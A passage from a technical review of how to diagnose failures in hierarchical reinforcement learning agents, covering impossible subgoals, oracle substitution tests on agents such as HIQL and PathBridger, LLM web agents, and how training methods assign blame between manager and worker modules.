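These agents choose a target in two steps, which can fail separately. A generator proposes candidate targets, and an estimator rates them so that the agent can pick one. An impossible target does harm only if the generator proposes it and the estimator rates it highly. If the estimator rejects it, the agent only wastes some computation. Some agents have no estimator and pursue whatever the generator proposes.

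Both steps belong to the manager, so from the log alone we can trace an impossible subgoal to the manager but not to the part that needs repair. Zhao and colleagues think nobody can train a generator never to propose impossible targets, because the ability to imagine new states that makes it useful also produces states that can't exist. So they concentrate on the estimator.

The estimator's mistakes come largely from its training data. These agents learn by hindsight relabelling, which takes a recorded move and attaches a target the agent could have been pursuing, usually a state it reached later in the same episode. This is efficient because even a failed episode contains many targets that the agent did reach. But it also means that the data contains no unreachable targets, so nothing in training prevents the estimator from giving them short distances.

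The remedy is to add examples with targets that the agent never reached. One method pairs the agent's moves with targets that the generator made up, which trains the estimator on the kinds of impossible state it will later have to rate. Another pairs moves with states from different episodes of the same task. If the agent took the shield first in one episode and the sword first in another, a move made with only the sword in hand can be paired with a state in which the agent held only the shield. The estimator can then learn that the agent can't get from the first state to the second.

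It learns this from a simple rule:

D(s, g) ← 1 + D(s′, g)

The estimated distance from a state s is one more than the estimated distance from the next state, s′. The distance from s′ counts as zero if s′ satisfies the target, and as infinite if the episode ends there without satisfying it. If the target is impossible, the distance never reaches zero, so each update raises the estimate. In the experiments, the estimator gave a probability for each number of steps up to a limit of 16, so the agent could read off the feasibility for any shorter time limit.

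Training the generator on states from other episodes made it propose more targets that were unreachable from the agent's current state, but training the estimator on the same states helped it reject such targets. Zhao and colleagues therefore relabel the data separately for each part. Retraining the whole manager on one set of examples might fix one part and damage the other.

### What happened when agents learned to reject targets

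The main experiment used Skipper on 12 × 12 versions of the sword-and-shield task. Zhao and colleagues trained it 20 times with different random seeds, each time on 50 fixed layouts for 1.5 million moves. They tested the agents on new layouts, 20 at each of four lava densities. The densities ranged from 0.25 to 0.55 and averaged 0.4, the same as in training. The tests were harder mainly because of the agent's starting state. Training episodes could start from any state that did not end the episode, including ones with items already in hand, but in the tests the agent always started without either item, at the far edge from the monster.

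About 3% of the generator's proposals were never reachable, and about 5% were unreachable from the agent's current state. Even low rates matter because Skipper compares many candidates before it picks one. At these rates, a set of 24 would contain about two impossible targets on average. Because the agent looks for the best plan, a target whose distance is underestimated is more likely to be chosen than its share of the candidates would suggest.

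Zhao and colleagues then added their estimator to Skipper, which already had its own. The added estimator made much smaller errors about both kinds of impossible target. The agent chose these targets as subgoals less often and succeeded more often on the new layouts. Zhao and colleagues plot these effects with 95% confidence intervals and describe the reductions as significant, without giving their size in numbers. The direction of the effect is therefore well supported, but it is hard to say what share of Skipper's failures came from impossible subgoals.

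The generator was trained the same way in every version compared, so the improvement came from better ratings, not better proposals. Avoiding impossible targets may not be the only reason the agent succeeded more often. The added examples also improved its distance estimates for faraway reachable targets, which would help it plan even if the generator never proposed an impossible one.

Training the estimator on only one kind of example shows how much those ordinary estimates matter. An estimator trained only on made-up targets identified impossible states well, but its estimates for reachable targets were so poor that the agent did badly on the test layouts. An estimator trained only on states drawn from across episodes gave inaccurate estimates of short distances, and its agent performed worst of all. Mixtures did much better, and the standard one took half its examples from the same episode,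 a quarter from other episodes and a quarter from the generator.

The best mixture depended on the task. In the sword-and-shield task, where the main problem was targets unreachable from the current state, examples from other episodes helped most. In a simpler task, where the agent starts with both items and there are no such targets, Skipper did best with a mixture of same-episode examples and made-up targets.

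A second agent, LEAP, suffered more from impossible targets because it plans a single sequence of subgoals, which one bad subgoal can ruin. It failed so often on the 12 × 12 sword-and-shield task that Zhao and colleagues could not analyse the results, so they moved it to an 8 × 8 grid. The new training examples also helped LEAP on the smaller grid, and considerably more on the simpler task.

The method has less support outside small grids. Zhao and colleagues also attached the estimator to DreamerV2, an agent that learns from imagined sequences of states, but the gain on Atari games was negligible after 100,000 interactions. They suggest that DreamerV2's internal description of the game had not settled by then and that longer training might show a difference, but they lacked the computing power to test this.

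The estimator also implicitly applies one of the two standards, because it learns how long the agent's current policy takes to reach a target. A reachable target that this worker always misses will therefore tend towards the same high estimate as one that no worker could reach. The agent can sensibly avoid both for now, but an investigator deciding whether the worker is worth retraining has to tell them apart, either by checking the rules of the task or by giving the same subgoal to a more capable worker.

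## Replacing one module and measuring the change

In a substitution test, the investigator replaces one module with a reference version, keeps the other fixed, and measures how the agent's success rate changes. Giving the same subgoal to a more capable worker is one example. The reference version is often an oracle built from knowledge the agent doesn't have, such as the true shortest path through a maze.

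To test the manager, the investigator freezes the worker and reruns the agent's failed tasks from the same starting states, with subgoals from the oracle instead of the manager. In the key-and-door task, the oracle would output "key", "door" and "exit" in turn. In the run where the manager sent the agent after the second key, the oracle's "door" subgoal would probably let the same worker finish. In the run that ended against the alcove wall, the manager had already output "door", so the oracle would change nothing and the worker would presumably get stuck again.

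The result is a difference between two success rates:

Δ = P(success | oracle, worker) − P(success | manager, worker)

The success rates before and after the replacement have to come from the same tasks, and a rerun of failed tasks needs a control. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of solving each of 100 tasks on any attempt. It will fail about 40 of them, and if the investigator reruns those 40 without changing anything, it will solve about 24. If the agent also solves 24 with an oracle in place of the manager, the oracle has not improved the success rate. The investigator should therefore rerun the failed tasks with the original manager too, or compare the two managers on the full set of tasks.

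Suppose the agent solves 20% of the full set with its own manager. The oracle could then produce any of these results:

| Success with oracle subgoals | What the result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | This worker can finish most tasks if it gets these subgoals | Why the manager's subgoals were worse |
| 55% | Different subgoals would prevent some of the failures | Whether the other failures come from the worker, the interface or the oracle |
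| 22% | Something other than subgoal choice limits the agent | Whether the manager chooses well, since its choices made little difference |
| 10% | The oracle's subgoals suit this worker less well than the manager's | Whether a better oracle would help |

A result of 22% suggests that the worker needs repair, but the manager may be just as bad, with errors that would only start to matter once the worker improved. Replacing the worker, or both modules together, would test whether this is so.

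### A manager that gets lost in long mazes

Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2025) ran this test on HIQL in *Option-aware Temporally Abstracted Value for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*. Park, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) designed HIQL, an agent that learns from a fixed set of recordings how to reach goals. Its manager proposes a subgoal, which is the encoded form of a state k steps ahead, and its worker picks actions to reach it. Both modules learn from a single value function, V(s, g), which estimates how far state s is from goal g. The manager learns to propose states with a high value for the final goal, and the worker learns to take actions that lead to states with a high value for the subgoal.

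Ahn and colleagues tested HIQL on eight maze tasks from the OGBench benchmark. With its own manager, the agent succeeded less than 20% of the time on many of them. When they kept the worker but replaced the manager with an oracle that always supplied a good, nearby subgoal, success rose to around 90%. They concluded that the worker is competent over short distances and that the manager is the main cause of failure.

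They considered whether the manager's poor choices came from the training method that turns values into a policy or from the values themselves. They thought the training method was an unlikely cause because the worker learns by the same method and does well. That argument isn't conclusive, since a method that works for choosing movements might work less well for predicting encoded states, but they also had direct evidence that the values were at fault.

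Park and colleagues had already worked out why distant goals are hard, using an agent on a line that steps left or right. They assumed that the error in a learned value grows in proportion to the distance from the goal. If the goal is T steps away, the probability that a hierarchical agent steps the wrong way is at most

Φ( −√2 / (σ√((T/k)² + 1)) ) + Φ( −√2 / (σ√(k² + 1)) )

where σ is the size of the error relative to the value, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The term containing T is the manager's chance of pointing the wrong way, and the other term is the worker's chance of stepping the wrong way. With σ = 0.1, k = 10 and a goal 100 steps away, each term is about 0.08. An agent without a manager would step the wrong way about 44% of the time at that distance, so the hierarchy helps a lot. If the goal is 1,000 steps away, the worker's term is still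 0.08, but the manager's has risen to 0.44, which is only slightly better than tossing a coin.

To see whether HIQL had this problem, Ahn and colleagues recorded near-optimal routes of 250 to 2,000 steps in four tasks and calculated the learned value at each point. The value should rise all the way to the goal. It did rise near the goal, where it closely matched the correct value. Farther away, it often fell as the robot made progress, so the value function ranked a state further along the route below the robot's current state.

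A wrong ranking affects what the manager learns because training weights each recorded subgoal by exp(β·A), where A is the value of the subgoal minus the value of the current state and β is a constant. With β = 1, a good subgoal with A = 2 gets a weight of about 7.4. If errors in the value function change A to −2, the weight falls to about 0.14, and the manager learns mostly from other examples.

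Discounting makes such reversals more likely. For mazes with a humanoid robot, Ahn and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.995 and a penalty of 1 for each step before the goal. The correct value rises by about 79 over the last 100 steps of a route. Over 100 steps starting 1,500 steps from the goal, it rises by only 0.07, so a very small error can reverse the ranking.

### Repairing the value function

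Ahn and colleagues repaired the manager's value function by training it over longer jumps. Ordinary training compares the value of a state with the value one step later. Their method, OTA, uses the value n steps later instead and counts the whole jump as one step. They call each jump an option that ends after n steps or at the goal, though it is only a stretch of recorded behaviour and the agent doesn't learn a new policy for it. With n = 20, a goal 1,500 steps away is 75 jumps away, and moving 100 steps closer from there raises the correct value by about 3.5 instead of 0.07.

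The change improved success in most of the difficult mazes. These are percentages, averaged over eight training runs:

| Robot and maze | Recorded data | HIQL | With OTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged, giant | Long trips to random places | 65 | 77 |
| Four-legged, giant | Short trips the agent must join up | 2 | 37 |
| Four-legged, large | Noisy exploration | 4 | 75 |
| Humanoid, giant | Long trips to random places | 12 | 92 |
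| Humanoid, large | Short trips the agent must join up | 28 | 57 |
| Humanoid, giant | Short trips the agent must join up | 3 | 79 |

These results support the diagnosis better than the oracle test does alone, because the repair targeted the suspected fault and kept the training method that Ahn and colleagues had ruled out as the cause. They also raised the discount factor without adding the longer jumps, a change that should have had a similar effect on the correct values. On four of the datasets, that version succeeded 0% to 22% of the time, while OTA succeeded 37% to 79% of the time. The longer jumps therefore seem to help by making the values easier to learn, as well as by reducing the discounting.

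The ranking of states explains some results better than others. Ahn and colleagues measured how often the value function ranked a state k steps further along a good route above the current one. For the humanoid in the giant maze with short trips, the proportion rose from 0.71 to 0.94. For the four-legged robot in the equivalent task, it rose only from 0.91 to 0.94, yet the success rate rose from 2% to 37%. A few wrongly ordered states at important junctions may do more damage than many elsewhere, or the change may have helped in another way. Ahn and colleagues also tuned OTA's settings for each task and took most of HIQL's scores from the benchmark's published results, so tuning may account for part of the gain.

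The benefit was much smaller when a robot arm worked from camera images. The success rate rose from 59% to 65% with two cubes, from 23% to 26% with three, and from 50% to 54% in a scene with drawers, windows and buttons. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that all their evidence for tasks longer than 1,000 steps comes from mazes, and that the repaired function still ranks some states wrongly.

### Nearer subgoals or better ones

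The oracle in the maze test set each subgoal at the centre of the next cell on the shortest path. HIQL's own manager set subgoals about 25 steps ahead for the four-legged robot and 100 for the humanoid. The oracle's subgoals may therefore have been nearer as well as better, and nearer subgoals are usually easier to reach.

Closer subgoals alone could produce a large improvement. Suppose a worker reaches a subgoal 25 steps away 80% of the time and one 10 steps away 97% of the time. On a 100-step route, it would reach four distant subgoals in a row with a probability of 0.8⁴, or 41%, and ten nearby ones with a probability of 0.97¹⁰, or 74%. The success rate would rise by 33 percentage points even if the manager's subgoals had always been in the right direction.

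A fairer oracle would give the point 25 or 100 steps along the shortest path. The results with OTA partly make up for the lack of that test. In the humanoid mazes, the repaired manager still set subgoals 100 steps ahead, and in the giant maze with long recorded trips the agent succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 12% for HIQL. In that task, at least, the worker could evidently reach subgoals at the original distance, and most of HIQL's failures came from where its manager placed the subgoals. The evidence is weaker for the four-legged robot in the giant maze with short recorded trips, where most attempts still failed after the repair.

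In *PathBridger*, Choi, Cho and Hong (2026) held the distance constant. They used two puzzles in which a robot arm presses buttons on a board, and pressing one button can change the state of others. For each puzzle, they calculated a correct sequence of presses and used the state of the board after the next press as a waypoint. They gave the agent this waypoint either as its task goal, which made the task short but still left the manager to choose the subgoals, or as a subgoal sent straight to the worker.

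They ran both versions on HIQL and on their own agent, PathBridger, whose worker first generates a path of intermediate states to the subgoal and then works out the actions that connect them. The success rates, in percent, are averages over only two training runs:

| Puzzle | Role of the waypoint | PathBridger | HIQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | Task goal | 40.0 | 12.8 |
| 3 × 3 | Subgoal | 98.7 | 37.2 |
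| 4 × 4 | Task goal | 52.0 | 7.2 |
| 4 × 4 | Subgoal | 98.7 | 2.4 |

PathBridger's manager still chose bad subgoals when the task was shortened so that the goal was one button press away, but its worker almost always succeeded when given the waypoint directly as its subgoal. The waypoints were the same in both versions of the test, so their distance can't explain the gap. Choi and colleagues conclude that proposing and selecting subgoals is the main remaining problem on these puzzles.

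HIQL's results on the puzzles are the opposite of its results in the mazes, where the manager was the bottleneck. Even with correct subgoals, its worker usually failed on the smaller puzzle and nearly always failed on the larger one. The finding that HIQL's manager is the bottleneck is therefore limited to those mazes. An engineer who applied it to the puzzles would retrain only the manager, but the worker needs retraining too and may be the only module that does.

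The worker may not fully explain the puzzle results either, because HIQL uses the kind of value-trained encoding that Hyeon and colleagues found can omit information the worker needs. Replacing the manager with an oracle leaves this encoding in place, so any errors it causes would look like worker errors.

*Mind the Gap* (2026) reports a result that looks more like the maze case. Its agent plans with a learned model, and it reached a 73.3% success rate on a pushing task when it was given correct subgoals and its low-level planner was kept frozen.

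### Web agents that follow human plans

In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) also supplied good subgoals and kept the same worker, but found that the worker was the main obstacle. Their agents carry out tasks on live websites, such as finding the opening hours of a shop's nearest branch. A language model writes a plan of subgoals, and the same model then tries to achieve each one by clicking, filling in forms, searching or opening links.

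These agents differ from HIQL because Aghzal and colleagues prompted existing language models to play both roles instead of training a manager and a worker. The two modules are sets of instructions to one model, so the plan is easy to replace, but neither module has its own parameters to retrain separately.

The reference plans came from a benchmark of 104 tasks in which experts had marked the essential steps. A small language model, gpt-5-nano, turned those marks into readable plans, which the researchers corrected by hand. With these plans, gpt-5-nano completed every subgoal in 38.5% of cases and succeeded at 36.4% of the tasks. Two other small models had lower success rates: 29.2% for claude-haiku-4.5 and 17.3% for gemini-flash-2.5.

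The human plans worked better than plans that gpt-5-nano wrote in ordinary language, but only slightly better than plans it wrote in PDDL, a formal notation that states what each step requires and achieves. The small gain over the PDDL plans, like the low scores, suggests that poor execution held the agent back. The agent's actions also showed this directly. About a third of them had no effect on the page, and when the agent tried to open a link directly, it reached a page that didn't exist 32% of the time.

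In every experiment, gpt-5-nano judged whether each subgoal and each task was complete, even when it had performed the task itself. The researchers checked 50 decisions of each kind by hand and agreed with 82% of the subgoal decisions and 86% of the task decisions. This error rate makes the exact scores unreliable but is unlikely to change the conclusion. Even if the judge had been wrong about 14% of all tasks, and every mistake had been a success it missed, the true success rate would be only about 50%.

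A more serious difficulty is that the human plans had fewer, larger steps. They averaged 3.04 subgoals, compared with 5.51 in the model's ordinary-language plans and 4.39 in its PDDL plans. Each subgoal in these reference plans covered more of the task, so it may have been harder to carry out, whereas in the mazes the oracle may have made the worker's job easier.

Aghzal and colleagues found that when the model's plan split a human step into smaller ones, a previously unachievable step became achievable in 68% of cases for ordinary-language plans and 73% for PDDL plans. However, splitting steps that were already compact could make them harder. A competent worker ought to manage "set the nearest store as the home store" without further instructions, so the failures are execution errors if they are judged against such a worker. Judged against the present worker, some of the human subgoals were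 poor choices, because a manager that accounted for that worker's limits would have given it smaller steps.

The agents also improved substantially after one round of replanning, in which the model revised its plan after exploring the site. The new plans matched the human ones less closely, yet the agents completed more of their subgoals. Some apparent failures to execute a good plan may therefore come from a plan that doesn't fit the website as the agent finds it.

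Execution seems to be at fault for these models on these tasks, but the test probably overstates how much. Aghzal and colleagues chose small, inexpensive models from 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how a larger model's failures would divide between planning and execution.

### When the learned manager beats the oracle

No manager could beat an oracle that always picked the best subgoal for its worker, but real oracles often don't do this. In *From Grasps to Dexterity* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a learned manager outperformed the oracle on several tasks.

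The agent controls a simulated robot hand that picks up a tool, such as a spray bottle or a pair of pliers, moves it to a target position and operates it. Both modules learn by imitating demonstrations, without reinforcement learning. The manager predicts where 16 points on the hand should be at the end of the current stage, and the worker moves the hand towards them. Yuan and colleagues' oracle supplied the hand positions recorded in the demonstrations at the end of each stage, and moved on to the next stage when the robot's hand came close enough.

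The agent succeeded in 54.1% of attempts with the oracle after training on 50 demonstrations per task, and in 57.8% after training on 100. It averaged 60.3% with its learned manager. The difference was small overall but large on some tasks. The learned manager reached 72.8% on the pump dispenser and 58.0% on the pliers, compared with at most 51.0% and 46.0% for the oracle. The oracle did better on the spray bottle, with 71.4% after 100 demonstrations compared with 61.4% for the learned manager.

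Yuan and colleagues attribute the oracle's weakness to its fixed sequence. If the hand knocks the tool sideways, the oracle still supplies the position that would have been right without the knock. The learned manager predicts a new subgoal from each observation, so it can send the hand to where the tool is now. Yuan and colleagues did not test this explanation separately, for example by updating the oracle's positions whenever the tool moved, but it fits how the two methods work.

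An oracle's privileged knowledge may be accurate when the episode starts but out of date a few seconds later. The human web plans had this weakness, at least until the agent replanned. The maze oracle avoided it by computing the shortest path from the robot's current position.

If the learned manager matches or beats a rigid oracle, it may still make many selection errors that a better oracle would expose. If the agent fails with the rigid oracle's subgoals, the investigator may blame the worker for missing a target that no longer made sense. In the hand experiment, the agent scored 57.8% with the oracle, but the worker didn't necessarily cause the failures that make up the other 42.2%.

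An investigator who replaces the learned manager with an oracle can compare results on individual tasks as well as the average. If the learned manager solves some tasks that the oracle fails, with the same worker and starting state, then the worker can do those tasks and the oracle's subgoals are a likely cause of the failure. The investigator should repeat each attempt several times to rule out luck.

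### Putting the agent at its subgoal

The reverse test keeps the manager and replaces the worker with a perfect one. In a simulator, the easiest way to do this is to move the agent directly to each subgoal as soon as the manager outputs it. If the agent then completes the task, the manager's subgoals were useful, which suggests that the worker caused the original failure.

In the key-and-door task, this works well for the run that ended in the alcove. The manager outputs "door", the simulator puts the agent at the open door, the manager outputs "exit", and the agent gets its reward. In the other run, the simulator puts the agent beside the useless second key. If the manager keeps choosing useless keys, even perfect execution won't help, so the test correctly locates the fault in the manager.

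But the test doesn't count impossible subgoals as manager errors. Suppose the manager outputs "exit" at the start, while the door is still locked. The simulator puts the agent on the exit and the episode ends in success. The result seems to show that the worker was at fault and the manager was not, although no worker could have walked through the locked door. The test would also miss the impossible targets that Zhao and colleagues studied, since the simulator can place an agent on a square enclosed by lava even though no route leads there.

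Moving the agent to a subgoal also takes no time. A manager that sends it back and forth across the map would therefore look as good as one that chose a direct route, unless the investigator deducts the steps a competent worker would have needed. Where dynamic programming is practical, it can calculate that number and identify unreachable subgoals. The investigator can then move the agent only when the subgoal is reachable and otherwise count the step as a failure.

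If a subgoal describes only part of a state, such as a robot's position but not its speed or posture, the investigator has to fill in the rest. The next step may be easier for a robot that the simulator places upright and motionless than for one that arrived running. Agents like HIQL pass subgoals as learned codes, and there may be no obvious way to turn those codes back into states.

The test is less misleading for an agent that screens its subgoals first. In *HERAKLES* (2025), the manager can choose only subgoals that a learned estimator predicts the current worker will reach reliably, apart from occasional exploration. If the estimator is accurate, the manager will seldom propose an impossible subgoal. The reverse test ignores feasibility, so it still can't check the estimator's accuracy.

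A safer version uses a better worker that still has to act in the environment, so an impossible subgoal stays impossible. Choi and colleagues did something close to this when they compared PathBridger with an agent that chose subgoals the same way but had a worker like HIQL's. Across eight tasks, average success was 46.0% with the HIQL-style worker and 60.7% with PathBridger's. The manager's subgoals were evidently good enough to allow more success than the HIQL-style worker achieved. PathBridger's worker isn't perfect, though, so a subgoal that both workers miss may still be reasonable.

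### What to match before comparing

A substitution test is most informative if the replacement changes only the quality of the module's decisions. For a test that replaces the manager, the investigator should check four things:

- Distance: the oracle's subgoals should be about as far ahead as the manager's own, measured in the steps that the worker needs. If the oracle can supply only nearby subgoals, the investigator can also give each waypoint to the agent as a task goal, as Choi and colleagues did, to see how much a shorter task helps by itself.

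- Time budget: both versions need the same limit for the whole episode and the same limit for each subgoal. Otherwise an oracle with ten short subgoals may get more time than a manager with four long ones. The log should also separate subgoals that the worker missed from subgoals that it never had time to attempt. In *LADDER* (2026), a benchmark of long robot tasks, the worker often used up most of the budget moving aimlessly as it tried to reach an object, so the agent never got to later parts of the plan. Counting those later subgoals as separate execution errors would exaggerate how many different things the worker can't do.

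- Encoding: the oracle's subgoals should pass through the same encoder as the worker's training data. Even then, the oracle has an advantage, because it encodes a real state exactly while the manager has to predict the code. Hyeon and colleagues measured this prediction error in two cube tasks and found that it was lower for encodings trained on actions than for encodings trained on values. To separate a bad choice from an imprecise code, the investigator can find the real state whose code is closest to the manager's output and give the worker that state's exact code. If success rises sharply, the manager was choosing roughly the right place and describing it badly.

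- Replanning rate: the oracle should be able to change its subgoal as often as the manager can, using the current state. In the robot-hand experiment, the manager made a new prediction each time the worker planned its next few movements, while the oracle waited for the hand to arrive. If the oracle has to follow a fixed sequence, the investigator can make the manager commit to its subgoals for equally long and run the comparison again.

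## Faults that neither module owns alone

An agent can do badly even if each of its modules is optimal by its own measure. Suppose the manager commands "leave the room", and the worker gets its reward for leaving in as few steps as possible. The room has two doors:

| Door | Steps to reach it | Steps left afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 3 | 20 | 23 |
| Far | 6 | 8 | 14 |

The worker takes the near door, and the agent loses 9 steps. Replacing either module with an oracle wouldn't help. An oracle worker would also take the near door, and an oracle manager would still have to command "leave the room" because the agent has no command for a particular door. The fault lies in the subtask's definition, which treats both doors as equally good places to finish.

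### Optimal parts, suboptimal whole

Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, introduced terms for this problem. In his method, MAXQ, a programmer divides a task into subtasks, each with a rule for when it ends and a pseudo-reward, used only in training, that ranks the possible endings. A policy is hierarchically optimal if it earns the highest total reward of any policy that the hierarchy allows. It is recursively optimal if the policy for each subtask is optimal given the policies of the subtasks below it. The agent that takes the near door is recursively optimal but not hierarchically optimal, since the hierarchy also allows a worker that takes the far door, which earns more total reward.

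In Dietterich's example, a robot must get from the left room to a goal in the right room, with a reward of −1 per move. The pseudo-reward for leaving the left room is 0 at both doorways, so the robot takes the shortest way out. The rest of the trip takes 2 moves from the upper doorway and 6 from the lower one. If the programmer sets the pseudo-rewards to −2 and −6 to match, the robot takes the doorway that makes the whole trip shortest, whichever square it starts from. In the example with the near and far doors, the matching pseudo-rewards are −20 and −8. The worker's totals would then be −23 for the near door and −14 for the far door, so it would choose the far door.

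These values are correct for only one goal, and they could send the robot to the wrong door if the goal moved. Dietterich settled for recursive optimality because a subtask that ignores its context is easier to reuse in other tasks, so the 9 lost steps result partly from making the worker reusable. He describes an algorithm by Dean and Lin that starts with guesses for the doorway values and corrects them until the agent is hierarchically optimal. But it has to solve the whole hierarchy repeatedly, which isn't always faster than solving the task without a hierarchy.

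A simpler remedy is to define several versions of the subtask that differ only in their pseudo-rewards. The manager could then choose between "leave by the near door" and "leave by the far door", and choosing the wrong one would be an ordinary selection error. So whether a module is to blame depends partly on the choices the designer gave it.

A badly defined subtask can also stop the agent from ever finishing. Dietterich imagines that the robot can also move west, and that the programmer ends the right-hand room's subtask when the robot reaches the goal or leaves the room, which seems natural because the left-hand room's subtask is defined similarly. From most squares a door is closer than the goal, so the robot goes back through the door, starts again in the left-hand room, and repeats this forever. A log would show every subtask succeeding while the task never ended. The programmer can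 fix this by counting only the goal as success in the right-hand room, but Dietterich warns that such bugs are hard to avoid in more complex tasks.

Ties cause a milder version of the problem. If both doors were 3 steps away, the worker could take either one and still be optimal, but the agent's total would be 23 steps through one door and 11 through the other. Swapping in an equally good worker that breaks ties differently could therefore change the total by 12 steps, and an investigator might mistake the difference for one in competence.

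To find these faults, the investigator can estimate the value of continuing from each state where a subtask may end. If those values differ a lot but the worker's reward is the same for all of the end states, the subtask's definition is a likely cause. Dietterich says the problem doesn't arise when a subtask has only one possible end state. But a subgoal that looks like a single state may still allow several end states if it leaves out part of the state, as HIRO's subgoals leave out the robot's speed.

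### Good subgoals kept too long

A manager can also choose the right subgoal and still lose reward because it can't switch to another until that one ends. Suppose two keys both open the door, and the manager picks the nearer one. On the way, the agent slips and slides to a square beside the other key. The subgoal hasn't ended, so the worker still walks to the first key. The choice was right when the manager made it, and the worker carried it out efficiently.

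Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, divide the resulting loss into two parts. They compare agents that keep each subtask until it ends with agents that choose again at every step. Since a manager can be trained for one arrangement and used in the other, there are four combinations. In a small gridworld with a reward of −1 per step, these are the expected returns:

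| What the manager learned to do | It must keep each subtask to the end | It can choose again at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Keep each subtask to the end | −12 | −11 |
| Choose again at every step | −14 | −8 |

Letting the manager switch subtasks partway through, without retraining it, saves 1 step. Liu and Jing call this loss execution suboptimality, which is different from an execution error because the worker may be perfectly competent. Retraining the manager with switching allowed saves another 3 steps, a loss they call policy suboptimality. The retrained manager does worst of all, at −14, if it has to keep its subtasks, presumably because it learned to pick some of them for their first few moves and then switch.

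In a two-level hierarchy, letting the manager choose again provably never lowers the expected return, provided the manager was optimal for the original arrangement and the worker stays fixed. The proof needs a further condition for deeper hierarchies, because a lower module may pursue a different reward from the module above it. A learned manager is seldom exactly optimal, so the proof doesn't guarantee an improvement in practice.

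Liu and Jing tested option-critic agents in a grid of four rooms where moves sometimes went wrong. In one version, the agent could slip to a neighbouring square. In the other, it could also jump to a random square anywhere on the grid. With a one-in-three chance of the disturbance, the agents took these average numbers of steps to finish:

| Disturbance | Options | Kept to the end | Same policies, free to switch | Trained for switching |
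|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | 4 | 48.8 | 41.8 | 16.5 |
| Slip | 8 | 28.9 | 23.4 | 16.8 |
| Jump | 4 | 138.4 | 110.2 | 72.7 |
| Jump | 8 | 131.3 | 104.8 | 69.1 |

Both changes reduced the average in all twelve settings tested. The exact sizes of the reductions are uncertain, especially with four options, where the agents varied widely. The last column also includes changes to the options, which kept learning along with the manager, so it isolates the manager's contribution less cleanly than the gridworld does.

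The results for simulated robots were mixed. Liu and Jing tested HAC, a goal-conditioned agent introduced in *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (Levy, Platt and colleagues, 2017). Letting it choose again at every step raised its success rate from 49.1% to 72.1% on one task, but by only 2 to 3 percentage points on three others. Retraining an option-based agent with free switching on a running task made almost no difference when it had two options. With eight, the average return rose by 7%, but returns varied between runs by much more than that.

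Commitment helps agents explore, so it isn't simply a design mistake. In the two grid settings that Liu and Jing highlight, agents that could switch subtasks from the start of training did worse than agents that learned with committed subtasks. A designer can therefore keep commitment during training and remove it afterwards.

An investigator can test whether an agent keeps some subgoals too long by rerunning the same agent and letting its manager choose again at every step. If the score rises, it does, and the increase measures part of the resulting loss. If the score doesn't rise, retraining the manager to switch freely might still help. Without this test, the investigator could mistake the loss for bad subgoal selection, because an oracle manager that updates its subgoal at every step also removes that loss.

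### Modules that adapt to each other

The manager and worker usually learn at the same time, so each adapts to the other's current behaviour. As with route A in the earlier example, a manager that avoids a subgoal its worker can't yet reach gives the worker little practice at reaching it. By the end of training, both modules may be free of errors by the present-worker standard, even though the agent still misses a reward it could have learned to earn.

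Suppose the manager outputs the subgoal "door" and the worker stops two squares short. How much this miss counts against the manager depends on the training method.

HAC trains the manager as if the worker were already optimal. In the training record, it replaces the manager's chosen subgoal with the square where the worker stopped, which Levy and colleagues call a hindsight action. The manager still gets a reward of −1 for each subgoal that doesn't complete the task, but no extra penalty when the worker misses the subgoal. Because the records no longer depend on how good the worker was, the manager can learn which sequence of squares leads to the exit while the worker is still learning to move between squares.

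Hindsight actions alone would teach the manager nothing about subgoals too far away to reach, so it might learn to prefer them. HAC therefore tests some subgoals by having the worker act without the random variation it normally uses to explore. If the worker doesn't reach the subgoal within H moves, the manager gets a penalty of −H.

With H = 5, suppose a useful subgoal has a value of −2 according to the hindsight records. If the worker can reach it, the value stays near −2. If no worker could reach it in five moves, the manager gets only penalties for it, and the value falls towards −5. If a better worker could reach it but this one can't, the manager gets both penalties and hindsight records. Hindsight records are much more common. With nine of them for each penalty, the value would be (9 × −2 − 5) / 10 = −2.3. HAC's manager therefore learns to avoid impossible subgoals but only slightly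 discounts those that the worker has yet to master.

Levy and colleagues also tried two other versions, one without the tests and one that penalized misses while the worker was exploring. Both did much worse. The manager evidently needs some penalty for misses, but it learns badly if the penalty also covers misses caused by the worker's random movements.

HIRO takes the current worker as it is, since it relabels old subgoals to fit that worker. Nachum and colleagues score each candidate subgoal by

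−½ Σ ‖aᵢ − μ(sᵢ, gᵢ)‖², summed over the recorded steps

where aᵢ is the recorded action and μ(sᵢ, gᵢ) is the action that the current worker would take under the candidate subgoal. Suppose the old worker was told to go 4 squares right but made only two feeble moves of 0.2. The present worker would make two moves of 1.0 under that subgoal, for a score of −0.64. If it would move 0.3 and then 0.2 under the subgoal "1 square right", that candidate scores −0.005 and replaces the original. If the worker hadn't improved, the original subgoal might score best and stay in the record. The manager would then learn what "4 squares right" leads to with this worker.

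*Strict Subgoal Execution* describes a method that attributes every missed subgoal to the manager. The manager picks a subgoal, a path planner finds waypoints to it, and the worker follows them. If the worker misses the subgoal, the manager's record has a return of zero and the episode ends, so the manager also loses any later reward. Another record credits the manager for the last waypoint the worker reached.

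The same miss therefore teaches the manager different things:

| Method | What the manager learns from the miss | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|
| HAC, ordinary record | The value of the square where the worker stopped | Towards subgoals the worker can't reach yet |
| HAC, tested subgoal | "Door" costs H | Away from subgoals the worker misses |
| HIRO | The result of a subgoal that fits the current worker | Towards what this worker can already do |
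| Strict Subgoal Execution | "Door" earns nothing, but the last waypoint was reachable | Away from anything the worker tends to miss |

*Strict Subgoal Execution* acknowledges that its approach can make the manager too conservative, and adds an exploration policy that sends the agent to places it has rarely visited. Its path planner also multiplies the cost of a path segment by max(1, 5ρ), where ρ is the failure rate around the segment's end point. A failure rate of 40% doubles the cost, while 10% leaves it unchanged. The agent may therefore take a longer route to avoid a corridor where the worker often gets stuck. The detour makes success more likely, but it also makes it harder to notice that the worker needs more training in narrow corridors.

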